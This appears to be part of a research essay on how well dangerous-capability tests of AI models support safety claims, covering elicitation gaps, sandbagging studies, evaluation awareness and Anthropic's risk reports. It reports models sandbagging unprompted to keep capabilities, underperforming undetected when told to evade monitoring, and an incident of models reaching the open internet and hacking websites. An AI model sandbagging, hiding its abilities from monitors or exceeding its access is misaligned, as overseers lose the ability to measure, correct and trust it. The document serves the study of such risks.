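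METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks, and models still failed some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are informative because the tasks require judgement, which matters in research. But human experts have to grade such work, so assessors can run only a few attempts, and the zero-success bound stays wide.

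### The assumptions behind a failed test

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies three assumptions about existing models that must be true before a failed test counts as evidence of safety. Their verdict on each assumption depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model acting on its own.

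| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors have considered all relevant routes to harm | Perhaps justifiable, with expert help | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people do not |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones | Potentially justifiable | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
| Assessors have drawn out the model's full relevant ability | Perhaps justifiable, if assessors have better access than attackers | Currently unclear how anyone could justify it |

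Developers also use today's tests to argue that they can safely train the next model. They look for precursor capabilities, which are simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this argument. Three extend the assumptions in the table to future routes to harm and to tests of precursors. The other four are that dangerous capabilities cannot appear without the precursors, that the gap between the two is wide enough for testers to notice, that developers track everything that improves their models, and that the developers' forecasts are accurate.

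Assessors can check some of this. They can use positive controls to test elicitation, at least for misuse, and run an uplift trial alongside a cheap proxy test to see whether the two agree. Auditors can verify which inputs a developer tracks. Anyone can score past forecasts against later models, although in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart found no track record to score. Nobody can confirm that a list of routes is complete, though outsiders can show that it is incomplete by finding a missing route. The order in which capabilities will appear is just as hard to establish beforehand, because a single advance could produce the precursor and the dangerous capability together.

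Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and regulators to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds. If a model completes a task, evaluators know it has the ability, but if it fails, they may just not have found the right method.

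This is correct as a claim about guarantees. But Barnett and Thiergart also write that evaluations "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities", which is too sweeping. In the earlier example, a failed test with a 10% miss rate reduced the probability of a dangerous capability from 20% to 2.4%, which is strong evidence by any ordinary standard. They acknowledge that, for misuse, assessors need only outperform the likely attackers. A team with a version of the model that never refuses, and permission to train it further, could plausibly outperform an amateur but might not outperform a government's experts. The team also loses much of its advantage if someone steals the model. The pessimism is better founded for a model that hides its abilities, because assessors have no comparable way to know how often their tests would miss a dangerous capability.

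### Evidence from deployment and from weaker models

Assessors can partly fill these gaps with evidence from outside the test. Once a model is public, its users try far more tasks, tools and combinations than any assessor could. If an AI agent often deletes people's files by mistake, the developer will soon hear about it, so a year without such complaints is good evidence that it rarely does.

For rare and deliberate harms, the sample size should be the number of people who seriously tried to cause the harm, not the number of users. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Suppose 100 million people use a model for a year, only 30 of them seriously try to make a weapon, and the authorities detect no successes. The sample size is 30, so the upper limit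 on the success rate is 9.5%. If the authorities would detect only half of the successes, the limit doubles to about 19%. Those 30 people also faced the model's safeguards, so their results are weak evidence of what a thief with an unprotected copy could do.

Poor data quality also weakens evidence from deployment. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. AI developers depend on similar data. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers disclose little about how people use their models and that incident reporting is mostly voluntary. Evidence from deployment also arrives only after release, which is too late if the first failure could be catastrophic.

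Before a new model is released, assessors have some reason to start with a low probability that it is dangerous if an earlier model caused no serious harm and the new one is only slightly better. They hardly need tests for a model far below the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that developers show a large margin of safety, because later tools may make a model more capable.

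The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the argument from failed tests a good one for models with low enough capabilities, but holds that confidence in it should fall as results approach a threshold. The argument also fails when capabilities jump between one model and the next, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. Assessors cannot test continuously, so a model may cross a threshold between two rounds of testing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) offers a mathematical model for estimating how likely testers are to miss a crossing and how far AI will have progressed before they detect it, but it requires the sensitivity of the tests as an input.

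AI systems may eventually stop failing tests for dangerous capabilities. *Safety Cases* rates the argument from inability as weak for highly capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some dangerous capabilities, such as making enough money online to pay for copies of itself. A developer of such a system would have to show that its safeguards work.

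## Experiments on models: elicitation gaps and sandbagging

The miss rates in the previous section were illustrations. Real ones depend on why a test misses a capability. Assessors may give the model too little time or poor tools, or the model may hold back. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as exam questions and hacking challenges. Their results give a fair idea of how large the errors can be, but none is a miss rate that an assessor could copy into a report.

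### How much better elicitation raises scores

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to let it work for longer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and evaluators usually cap the number a model can use on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) raised the caps on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit answers repeatedly within an attempt.

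| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
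| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain differed widely between models. The two software benchmarks already had generous budgets, so there was less additional capability to find.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed UK AISI's data on hacking, which is closer to a dangerous capability. In 71 capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Even with these very large budgets, the results are therefore only a lower bound on what most of the models could do.

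Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five of the other benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points from the first submission to the best. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rise was 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Which figure matters for a risk assessment depends on how soon the user would find out whether an attempt had worked. A hacker usually learns at once, while a novice growing a pathogen may not find out for weeks. Both figures count a task as solved if any submission was right, so a real user would still have to pick out the correct one.

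Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A developer that keeps the same budget cap for each new model may therefore understate its progress by more each time.

A fixed cap also lowers some models' scores more than others', even among models of the same period. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured the effect of letting models spend more than $0.80 per task on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3, but GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6, because it had already solved most of the challenges within its ability for $0.80 or less. On a benchmark of defensive security work, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement.

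A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, for example by making it write a plan before it acts. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points, excluding runs that crashed because of a software fault. The gap is 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap.

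Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found more support for the prediction. Strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and improved its score in all 72 runs, but stronger target models gained less because they made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct. Assessors can't count on the gap shrinking as models improve, especially on hard tasks where even the best models still make many such errors.

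**Further training.** Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported the largest single jump in scores, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They took gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and retrain, and trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, to see what an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars of computing power could achieve. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it scored above human experts.

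The gain came partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at biology. The retrained model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Some techniques did not help. For example, Wallace and colleagues asked the model the same question many times and took the most common answer, but its biology scores did not improve. A failure after this much effort is far better evidence of a limit on the model's abilities than a failure on one attempt with a standard prompt.

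Training can also multiply a low score without making it high. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a small model trained on hacking tasks solved 7.7% of a set of challenges on its first try, compared with 2.0% for the original model. With two tries, the figures were 9.6% and 3.0%.

Because of these gains, *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about a test configuration. "The model solved 40% of the challenges" might describe a model close to its limit or one that would solve 60% with a larger budget.

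### Models trained to underperform

To study sandbagging, researchers need to know what a model is hiding, so they often train models to hide a known ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a specific password. Researchers can measure the skill with the password, then test whether an evaluator could elicit it without the password. Training the model on a few good demonstrations was often enough to elicit the skill.

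Later experiments mostly had similar results. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) found that further training brought out hidden skills but a common way of adjusting a model's internal activity did not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reported an adjustment that did. The researchers used two to five pairs of examples to find the internal pattern that separated a model's honest behaviour from its locked behaviour, then set that pattern to its honest level. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the difference between the locked and honest scores, about as much as further training did.

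Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the adjustment passed a threshold close to the honest level. An evaluator who tried a weaker adjustment would have seen no change and might have concluded that the model was not sandbagging. The pattern also depended on whether the underperformance came from a prompt, training on examples or training with rewards, so an adjustment fitted to one kind may fail to detect another.

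In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were locked. Identifying a sandbagging model among unfamiliar ones is harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, led by UK AISI, between a red team and a blue team. After an easier trial game, the blue team had to identify which two of the red team's five models underperformed unless they received a hidden trigger. For comparison, it also had a small model that it knew to be honest. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

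| | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In both phases of the final game, the blue team did worse than coin flips would on average. In the first phase, it missed a sandbagging model, Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its deliberate mistakes looked like real ones. The blue team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The blue team judged that Oak was sandbagging in the first phase but retracted that judgment in the second.

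The false alarms had several causes. The red team had given two honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument. These habits made the transcripts look suspicious, and the double negatives also set off a detector that reads signs of deception from a model's internal activity. A third honest model, Yew, was a copy of the small comparison model, padded to look larger. The blue team put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, mainly because it expected more from a model of that apparent size. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, since it could win only by giving at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest one.)

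Changing the prompt didn't separate the two groups either, because some honest models improved more than Cedar did. Training a model on a single correct example of the task was the most useful method. It raised Cedar's scores sharply, which is how the blue team caught the model. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking challenges, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

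That result also shows why sandbagging is hard to detect. Supplying the hidden trigger raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35 points came from something other than the skill it was hiding. Single-example training also raised the scores of two honest models by 10 points on some tasks. A jump in score after training therefore doesn't show whether a model was sandbagging before, but it does show what the model can do with an example to follow, which is usually more important for a capability assessment.

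The contest involved one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial game, so the figures in the table are not general detection rates. The models also differ from a real sandbagging model in ways that could make the blue team's task easier or harder. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with goals of their own. But because the red team trained the underperformance in directly, the models could underperform without reasoning about it, so their written reasoning couldn't reveal it.

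*Did you lie?* (2026) reused Cedar and Oak to test an easier method, asking the models directly. It put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to a group of models, including ordinary ones that had no sandbagging to confess. An ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) falsely confessed on three questions, and one with 8 billion did so on six. Three other ordinary models made no false confessions. A confession from a Llama model is therefore weak evidence unless assessors know how often similar honest models confess.

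### Models told to underperform

Many models can also underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models first took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and were then asked to get a specified lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more likely to comply. This suggests that models get better at sandbagging as they improve, but the experiment did not test whether a model would sandbag without being asked.

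Such experiments are also convenient for testing sandbagging detectors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) evaluates a statistical detector that needs only a model's results on each item. It compares the model's pattern of successes and failures with those of 171 genuine models, so a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones stands out. With its threshold set to flag 10% of genuine models, the detector caught 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on targeted items, but only 11 of 31 in which it underperformed evenly across the test. The items came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so the rates may differ for tests of skill.

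Suppose that 5% of models sandbag on a test. If sandbagging models target particular items, an alarm from this detector raises the probability that a model is sandbagging to about 32%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.6%. If they underperform evenly across items, no alarm lowers it only to 3.6%. The lack of an alarm could therefore be good evidence that a model isn't sandbagging or almost no evidence, depending on which kind of sandbagging the assessors are worried about.

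Reading a model's reasoning may not fill this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring.

### Models that underperform unprompted

The evidence is thinnest for models that sandbag without being told to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5 scenarios in which it had a long-term goal. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for the goal. Nobody told it to underperform, but the wording of the goal significantly influenced how deceptive it was. The result shows that a current type of model can recognize that a high score would have an unwanted consequence and underperform to avoid it. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary capability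 tests, where the prompt doesn't normally supply such a goal.

Apollo also has a version of its sandbagging test that gives the model no goal. OpenAI ran this version, among others, on a model late in its training and found long passages of reasoning about the purpose of the exercise and what would earn a reward. The passages were so convoluted that OpenAI had trouble telling whether the model believed it was being tested. Such reasoning is a warning sign, but a model can reason this way without underperforming.

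Developers also look for sandbagging in their own records. Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging and found none. Running the same monitoring on password-locked copies of the model, as a positive control, would show how reassuring that result is.

Assessors can also check whether a model answers less accurately when told it is taking a dangerous capability test, which would suggest sandbagging. In the design that *Propensities Please* (2026) describes, a model answers ordinary questions, then answers them again under a note presenting them as such a test. The researchers first trained their models on invented documents about these tests, but assessors could use the comparison on any model.

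Because the design keeps only the questions that the model got right without the note, an honest model's score can fall the second time even if the note has no effect. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each of these questions correctly, it will score about 80% the second time, 20 points below its perfect first score. Assessors can correct for this by also repeating the questions without the note.

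### How well models recognise tests

A model that sandbags only on dangerous capability tests has to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

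The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model tested did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall. All of these models now have successors, which may well do better.

Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what models notice by themselves, because they asked the question directly and chose the wording that worked best for each model. This holds only if the models answered honestly. The scores also depend on which real conversations are in the collection. Every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, so part of what the models recognise is writing style. A developer's private records could give a different score.

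Researchers can also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning-length setting and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. But these rates are hard to compare between reports. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo had earlier measured 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint (a saved version from training) and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between 27.7% and 43% for versions of the same model suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenario, the checkpoint and the reasoning setting.

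A model can also distinguish test prompts from real ones without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a signal of this distinction in the internal activity of six open-weight models, which anyone can download. At the best place to look in each model, the signal separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet on an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained not even a weak sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal on a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test.

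Models may notice many tests without saying so, or the signal may partly track something else, such as the difference in style between casual chats and benchmark questions. Either way, a low rate of remarks about testing is poor evidence that a model mistook the test for real use.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises studies with differing results on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers.

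*Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, provides some of the clearest evidence that models behave differently when told they are being evaluated. When the researchers began each prompt with a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias fell greatly in almost all the models. The sentence may have made the models more guarded, and such an explicit statement is a stronger cue than most tests contain.

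Developers have reported smaller effects. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with two models and found 73 cases of serious misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of 53%. Astra showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it might have behaved better because it knew it was being tested. But when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced such awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although recognition that the models didn't voice still could.

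Nearly all of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than how well they perform. If a model gives less biased answers when it recognises a test, that doesn't show it would hide a skill. Recognition can even raise a capability score, because the model may use information about the test to cheat. Heidari and colleagues' finding also complicates all studies that sort results by voiced awareness, since the "unaware" group may contain many cases where the model recognised the test without saying so.

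### What each problem should do to a finding

Assessors can estimate an elicitation gap before they close it. Suppose a model scores 55% on a set of hacking challenges with a budget of $0.80 per task, and the developer has decided that 70% would indicate a dangerous level of skill. The three gains in *Beyond Success Rate* would raise the model's score to 57.6%, 65.3% or 73.8%. If the assessors consider the gains equally likely, the probability that the model would reach 70% with a larger budget is about one in three.

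The assessors should report that probability, because the direction of the error is known and Dethier's rule applies. They should have low confidence in this forecast, because it is based on gains from only three other models. They can then run the test with a larger budget and replace the forecast with a measurement. If the score levels off as the budget grows, they can be more confident about what that model can do with that scaffold. They shouldn't add up published gains from budgets, scaffolds and training, because the methods may fix some of the same errors. They should also allow for better tools that users may build after the release.

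When a model sandbags, more testing of the same kind can make a wrong result look more reliable. If a model that could score 80% deliberately scores 40%, extra questions only narrow the confidence interval around 40%.

The effect on the probability depends on how likely a capable model is to sandbag. The table extends the earlier example, with its 20% starting probability and 10% miss rate, by adding a chance that a capable model would sandbag and fail every time.

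| Chance that a capable model would sandbag | P(capable) after one failed test | After ten failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 8.5% | 7.0% |

Even without any sign of sandbagging, assessors should raise their probability slightly if they think the model can recognise the test and underperform on it. They should also lower their confidence, because nobody has a reliable figure for the first column. A large drop in performance on questions labelled as dangerous, or an alarm from a detector with a known false alarm rate, would justify a much larger increase.

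Training the model on correct examples is often the better response, because it can show what the model can do without establishing why it scored low before. If a score rises from 40% to 80% after training, assessors should base their estimate on 80%, whatever the reason for the earlier result. The higher score may overstate the help an ordinary user could get from a model that only its developer can retrain, but it is a fair estimate for someone who has stolen a copy of the model or is using an open-weight one. The method also requires a correct example of the task. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, a stronger model supplied the examples, but there may be no stronger model to do this for a developer's most capable one, and no human expert who can do it for the hardest tasks.

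Evidence that a model recognised a test is a reason to lower confidence in its score, but it doesn't by itself show whether the score is too high or too low. Assessors should raise the probability of a dangerous capability if the model does worse when it recognises the test than on matched tasks it takes to be real. If the model does better when it recognises the test, they should look for cheating before counting the score as evidence of skill.

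## How developers and institutes word their findings

Developers and testing institutes know about most of these problems but handle them very differently in their published reports. Anthropic's reports are the most useful to compare because the company has rated the same dangers repeatedly since October 2025, and both its ratings and its way of expressing doubt have changed.

### Four ratings in February 2026

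In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave a risk level for each of four dangers, based mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

| Danger | Anthropic's view of the model | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model itself | In heavy use inside the company, but without dangerous coherent goals | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research | Far from able to fully automate research | "Very low" |
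| Known chemical or biological weapons | Highly knowledgeable, with safeguards in place | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced teams | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The risk ratings don't follow the model's abilities. Opus 4.6 knew a great deal about existing weapons, yet Anthropic rated their danger lower than that of novel weapons, where it thought the model could not yet help. Safeguards explain part of this, because Anthropic had real-time filters against requests about known weapons. Severity explains some more, since a novel weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. The rest is uncertainty, which Anthropic included in the rating. Readers can't tell how much each factor contributed, or whether a better test would lower the rating.

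None of the ratings includes a number. On automated research, Anthropic explained that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". That disagreement is a reason to publish the range of estimates, as President Obama's advisers could have done before the bin Laden raid. A range, for example 0.1% to 5%, would have given readers more information than a single adjective.

Anthropic also rated both the risk that its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. It judged both to be very low for automated research, but the two can differ. A company whose model is slightly weaker than its rivals' adds little risk even if the whole field is dangerous, so a rating of "low" that doesn't specify which risk it describes could be true of one and false of the other.

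### The grounds for "very low"

Anthropic offered five pieces of evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate its research:

- On average, the model solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems.
- It came at or near the top of the scale on most tasks in one internal set of research tests.
- On another internal set, it scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only for a score below 0.6.
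- None of 16 staff members thought that the model could soon replace such a researcher.
- The company's best estimate was that AI progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had "low confidence in this".

Neither set of internal tests could still support the claim that the model was too weak. The remaining evidence was the software problems, the survey and the trend.

The wording of its question weakens the survey, which otherwise looks like the strongest of these. Anthropic asked staff whether there was a probability above 50% that, with three months of improvements to tools and scaffolding, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Someone who put the probability at 45% would have answered no. The 16 people who answered no may therefore all have thought it nearly as likely as not. Anthropic could just as easily have asked for the probability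 itself.

The survey also did not test the ability named in the threshold, which was to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that cannot replace any one researcher might still make all of them much faster. The same 16 people estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Doubling each person's output need not double the pace of research, because experiments also need computing power and time, but a reader would want to know how much Anthropic thinks the two gains differ.

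To its credit, Anthropic allowed for an elicitation gap by including three months of better tools in the question. It also acknowledged that its coverage was incomplete because it used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as energy and weapons development. It discussed sandbagging in its treatment of sabotage but not for this question. Of the five pieces of evidence, Anthropic stated its confidence in only the trend, which was the most likely to show that AI was already speeding up research. It did not state its confidence in its verdict of "very low", which METR found the report did not adequately support.

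### Did the rating for automated research change?

Accounts of Anthropic's August 2026 report disagree about whether the rating for automated research changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, describes the rating as staying at "low", with less conviction than before. But the February table lists it as "very low", so it rose to "low" in August, a rating METR agreed with.

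The confusion goes back to February, when Anthropic summed up all four dangers with "risks are low" and twice called the risk from automated research low in a section that concluded it was very low. If "low" and "very low" are separate steps on a scale, the rating rose by one step in August while confidence fell. If Anthropic used "low" loosely for anything small, the rating may not have changed. The formal verdicts support the first reading. Organisations that track these ratings wouldn't have to choose between the two readings if Anthropic gave each step a range of probabilities or expected harm.

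In August, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company now looks for "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", and it judged that this had not happened. The new threshold is easier to measure than "dramatically accelerate", but the change means that "not crossed" in August is a different finding from "not crossed" in February.

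### Automated research: confidence beside the rating

Anthropic's confidence about automated research had begun to fall before August. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model beat top human performance on every task in the company's research tests, saturating them. On a task about speeding up computer code, it achieved a 399-fold speedup, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had itself scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which reached 252-fold, so the measure was noisy even before it stopped being useful. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet substitute for its researchers, especially senior ones, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

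The April verdict depended partly on an explanation of why Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the faster improvement to advances by human researchers and not to AI speeding up the research. That may well have been right, but testing the model alone cannot confirm what caused the improvement.

By August, the company was using a stronger unreleased model, Model 2, for much of its own work. Axios quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before, which it blamed on saturated tests.

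This explains well why confidence fell, and a reader can infer the remedy, which is to build harder tests. It is less clear what the lower confidence applies to, because such remarks have been attached to three different claims. SiliconANGLE places the remark directly after the finding that progress had not doubled. Axios applies it to Model 2. In its later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put a similar remark next to the verdict that the risk was low. A reader who is less sure that progress has not doubled should think it more probable that the threshold has been crossed, which METR considered plausible. The same reader might still be nearly certain that no catastrophe had followed, because crossing the threshold is only an early warning.

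In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi compares two measures from the August report that also suggest different amounts of progress for Model 2. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi takes to be about a month's progress. On a measure of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suspects that the index understates Model 2 because the company may have built the model for internal research and neglected general skills.

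The substitution measure is more relevant to a risk that comes from automated research. It also put Mythos 5 below the older Mythos Preview, so either the newer model was worse at research or the measure has an error of several points. A gain of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 is probably too large to be noise alone. Disagreement between measures lowers confidence for a different reason than saturation does, and it needs a different remedy, which is to find out why the measures disagree.

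### Misalignment: uncertainty inside the rating

In the same report, Anthropic treated uncertainty about misalignment differently. It broke the risk into parts and argued that each was small. As thezvi explains the method, risk means the total expected catastrophic harm that the company's safeguards would fail to prevent. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

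Under this definition, a "low" risk means low expected harm, not a low chance of harm. But SiliconANGLE reported the February rating as a "very low" chance of trouble, and many readers would probably interpret it the same way. An unlikely event with enormous consequences can have the same expected harm as a likely event with small ones, but the two require different preparations.

Anthropic gave most of the parts verbal probabilities. It called unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning a dangerous tendency that shows up across many situations and that nobody has noticed, "very unlikely". It also thought it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. On the scale American intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the probability that the misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards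 is between 2 and 8%. Few people would call that very low for something that could end in catastrophe. Anthropic presumably has much smaller figures in mind, or thinks that most such misalignment would do limited harm, but readers can't tell which from the wording.

The "very unlikely" judgment combines weaker judgments from four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each support "unlikely". Experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave and a review of how the company trained its current models support only "somewhat unlikely". Combining evidence this way is legitimate if the lines are independent.

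For illustration, suppose assessors start at 50%. On its own, each of the stronger lines would take them to 20%, and each of the weaker ones to 30%. In odds, these are 1/4 and 3/7, so all four together give

(1/4)² × (3/7)² ≈ 0.0115, or a probability of about 1.1%.

But all four depend largely on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act without overseers noticing. A model with such capabilities could produce reassuring evidence on all four lines whether or not it was misaligned. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The next table adds a chance that the model has these capabilities.

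| Chance that the model can hide misalignment from all four lines | P(misaligned) after all the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 9.9% |

At 10%, nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the shared assumption, so a fifth line of evidence with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. The limitations Anthropic lists include covert capabilities that are stronger than it believes, sudden changes in capability as models grow, more evaluation awareness than expected, and misalignment that appears only in particular situations and is harder to find or more harmful than expected.

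Taken together, Anthropic's claims supported a rating of very low, but thezvi quotes the company as writing that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low" because of increased uncertainty. Axios and other outlets attributed the rise to recent cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations are compatible, because the incidents were evidence about Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour as well as about the models. According to thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's troubles.

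Raising the rating from "very low" to "low" is correct for estimating expected harm. If the incidents raised the chance of undetected misbehaviour from 1% to 10%, the probability in the table should rise from 2.1% to 9.9%, even if no line of evidence has changed. Under Dethier's rule, the estimate should also move, because the direction of the error is known.

Two problems remain. Anthropic rates one part of the overall risk, deliberately engineered misalignment such as a hidden trigger planted during training, as "low". thezvi points out that this sets a minimum for the overall rating, since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. So either the appeal to caution made no difference, or Anthropic was using "low" for quantities of different sizes. The second problem will arise if Anthropic improves its detection and returns the rating to "very low", because readers may conclude that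 its models have become safer when only its knowledge has improved. Anthropic could prevent this by publishing two figures each time, one from the arguments and one after allowing for doubt about them.

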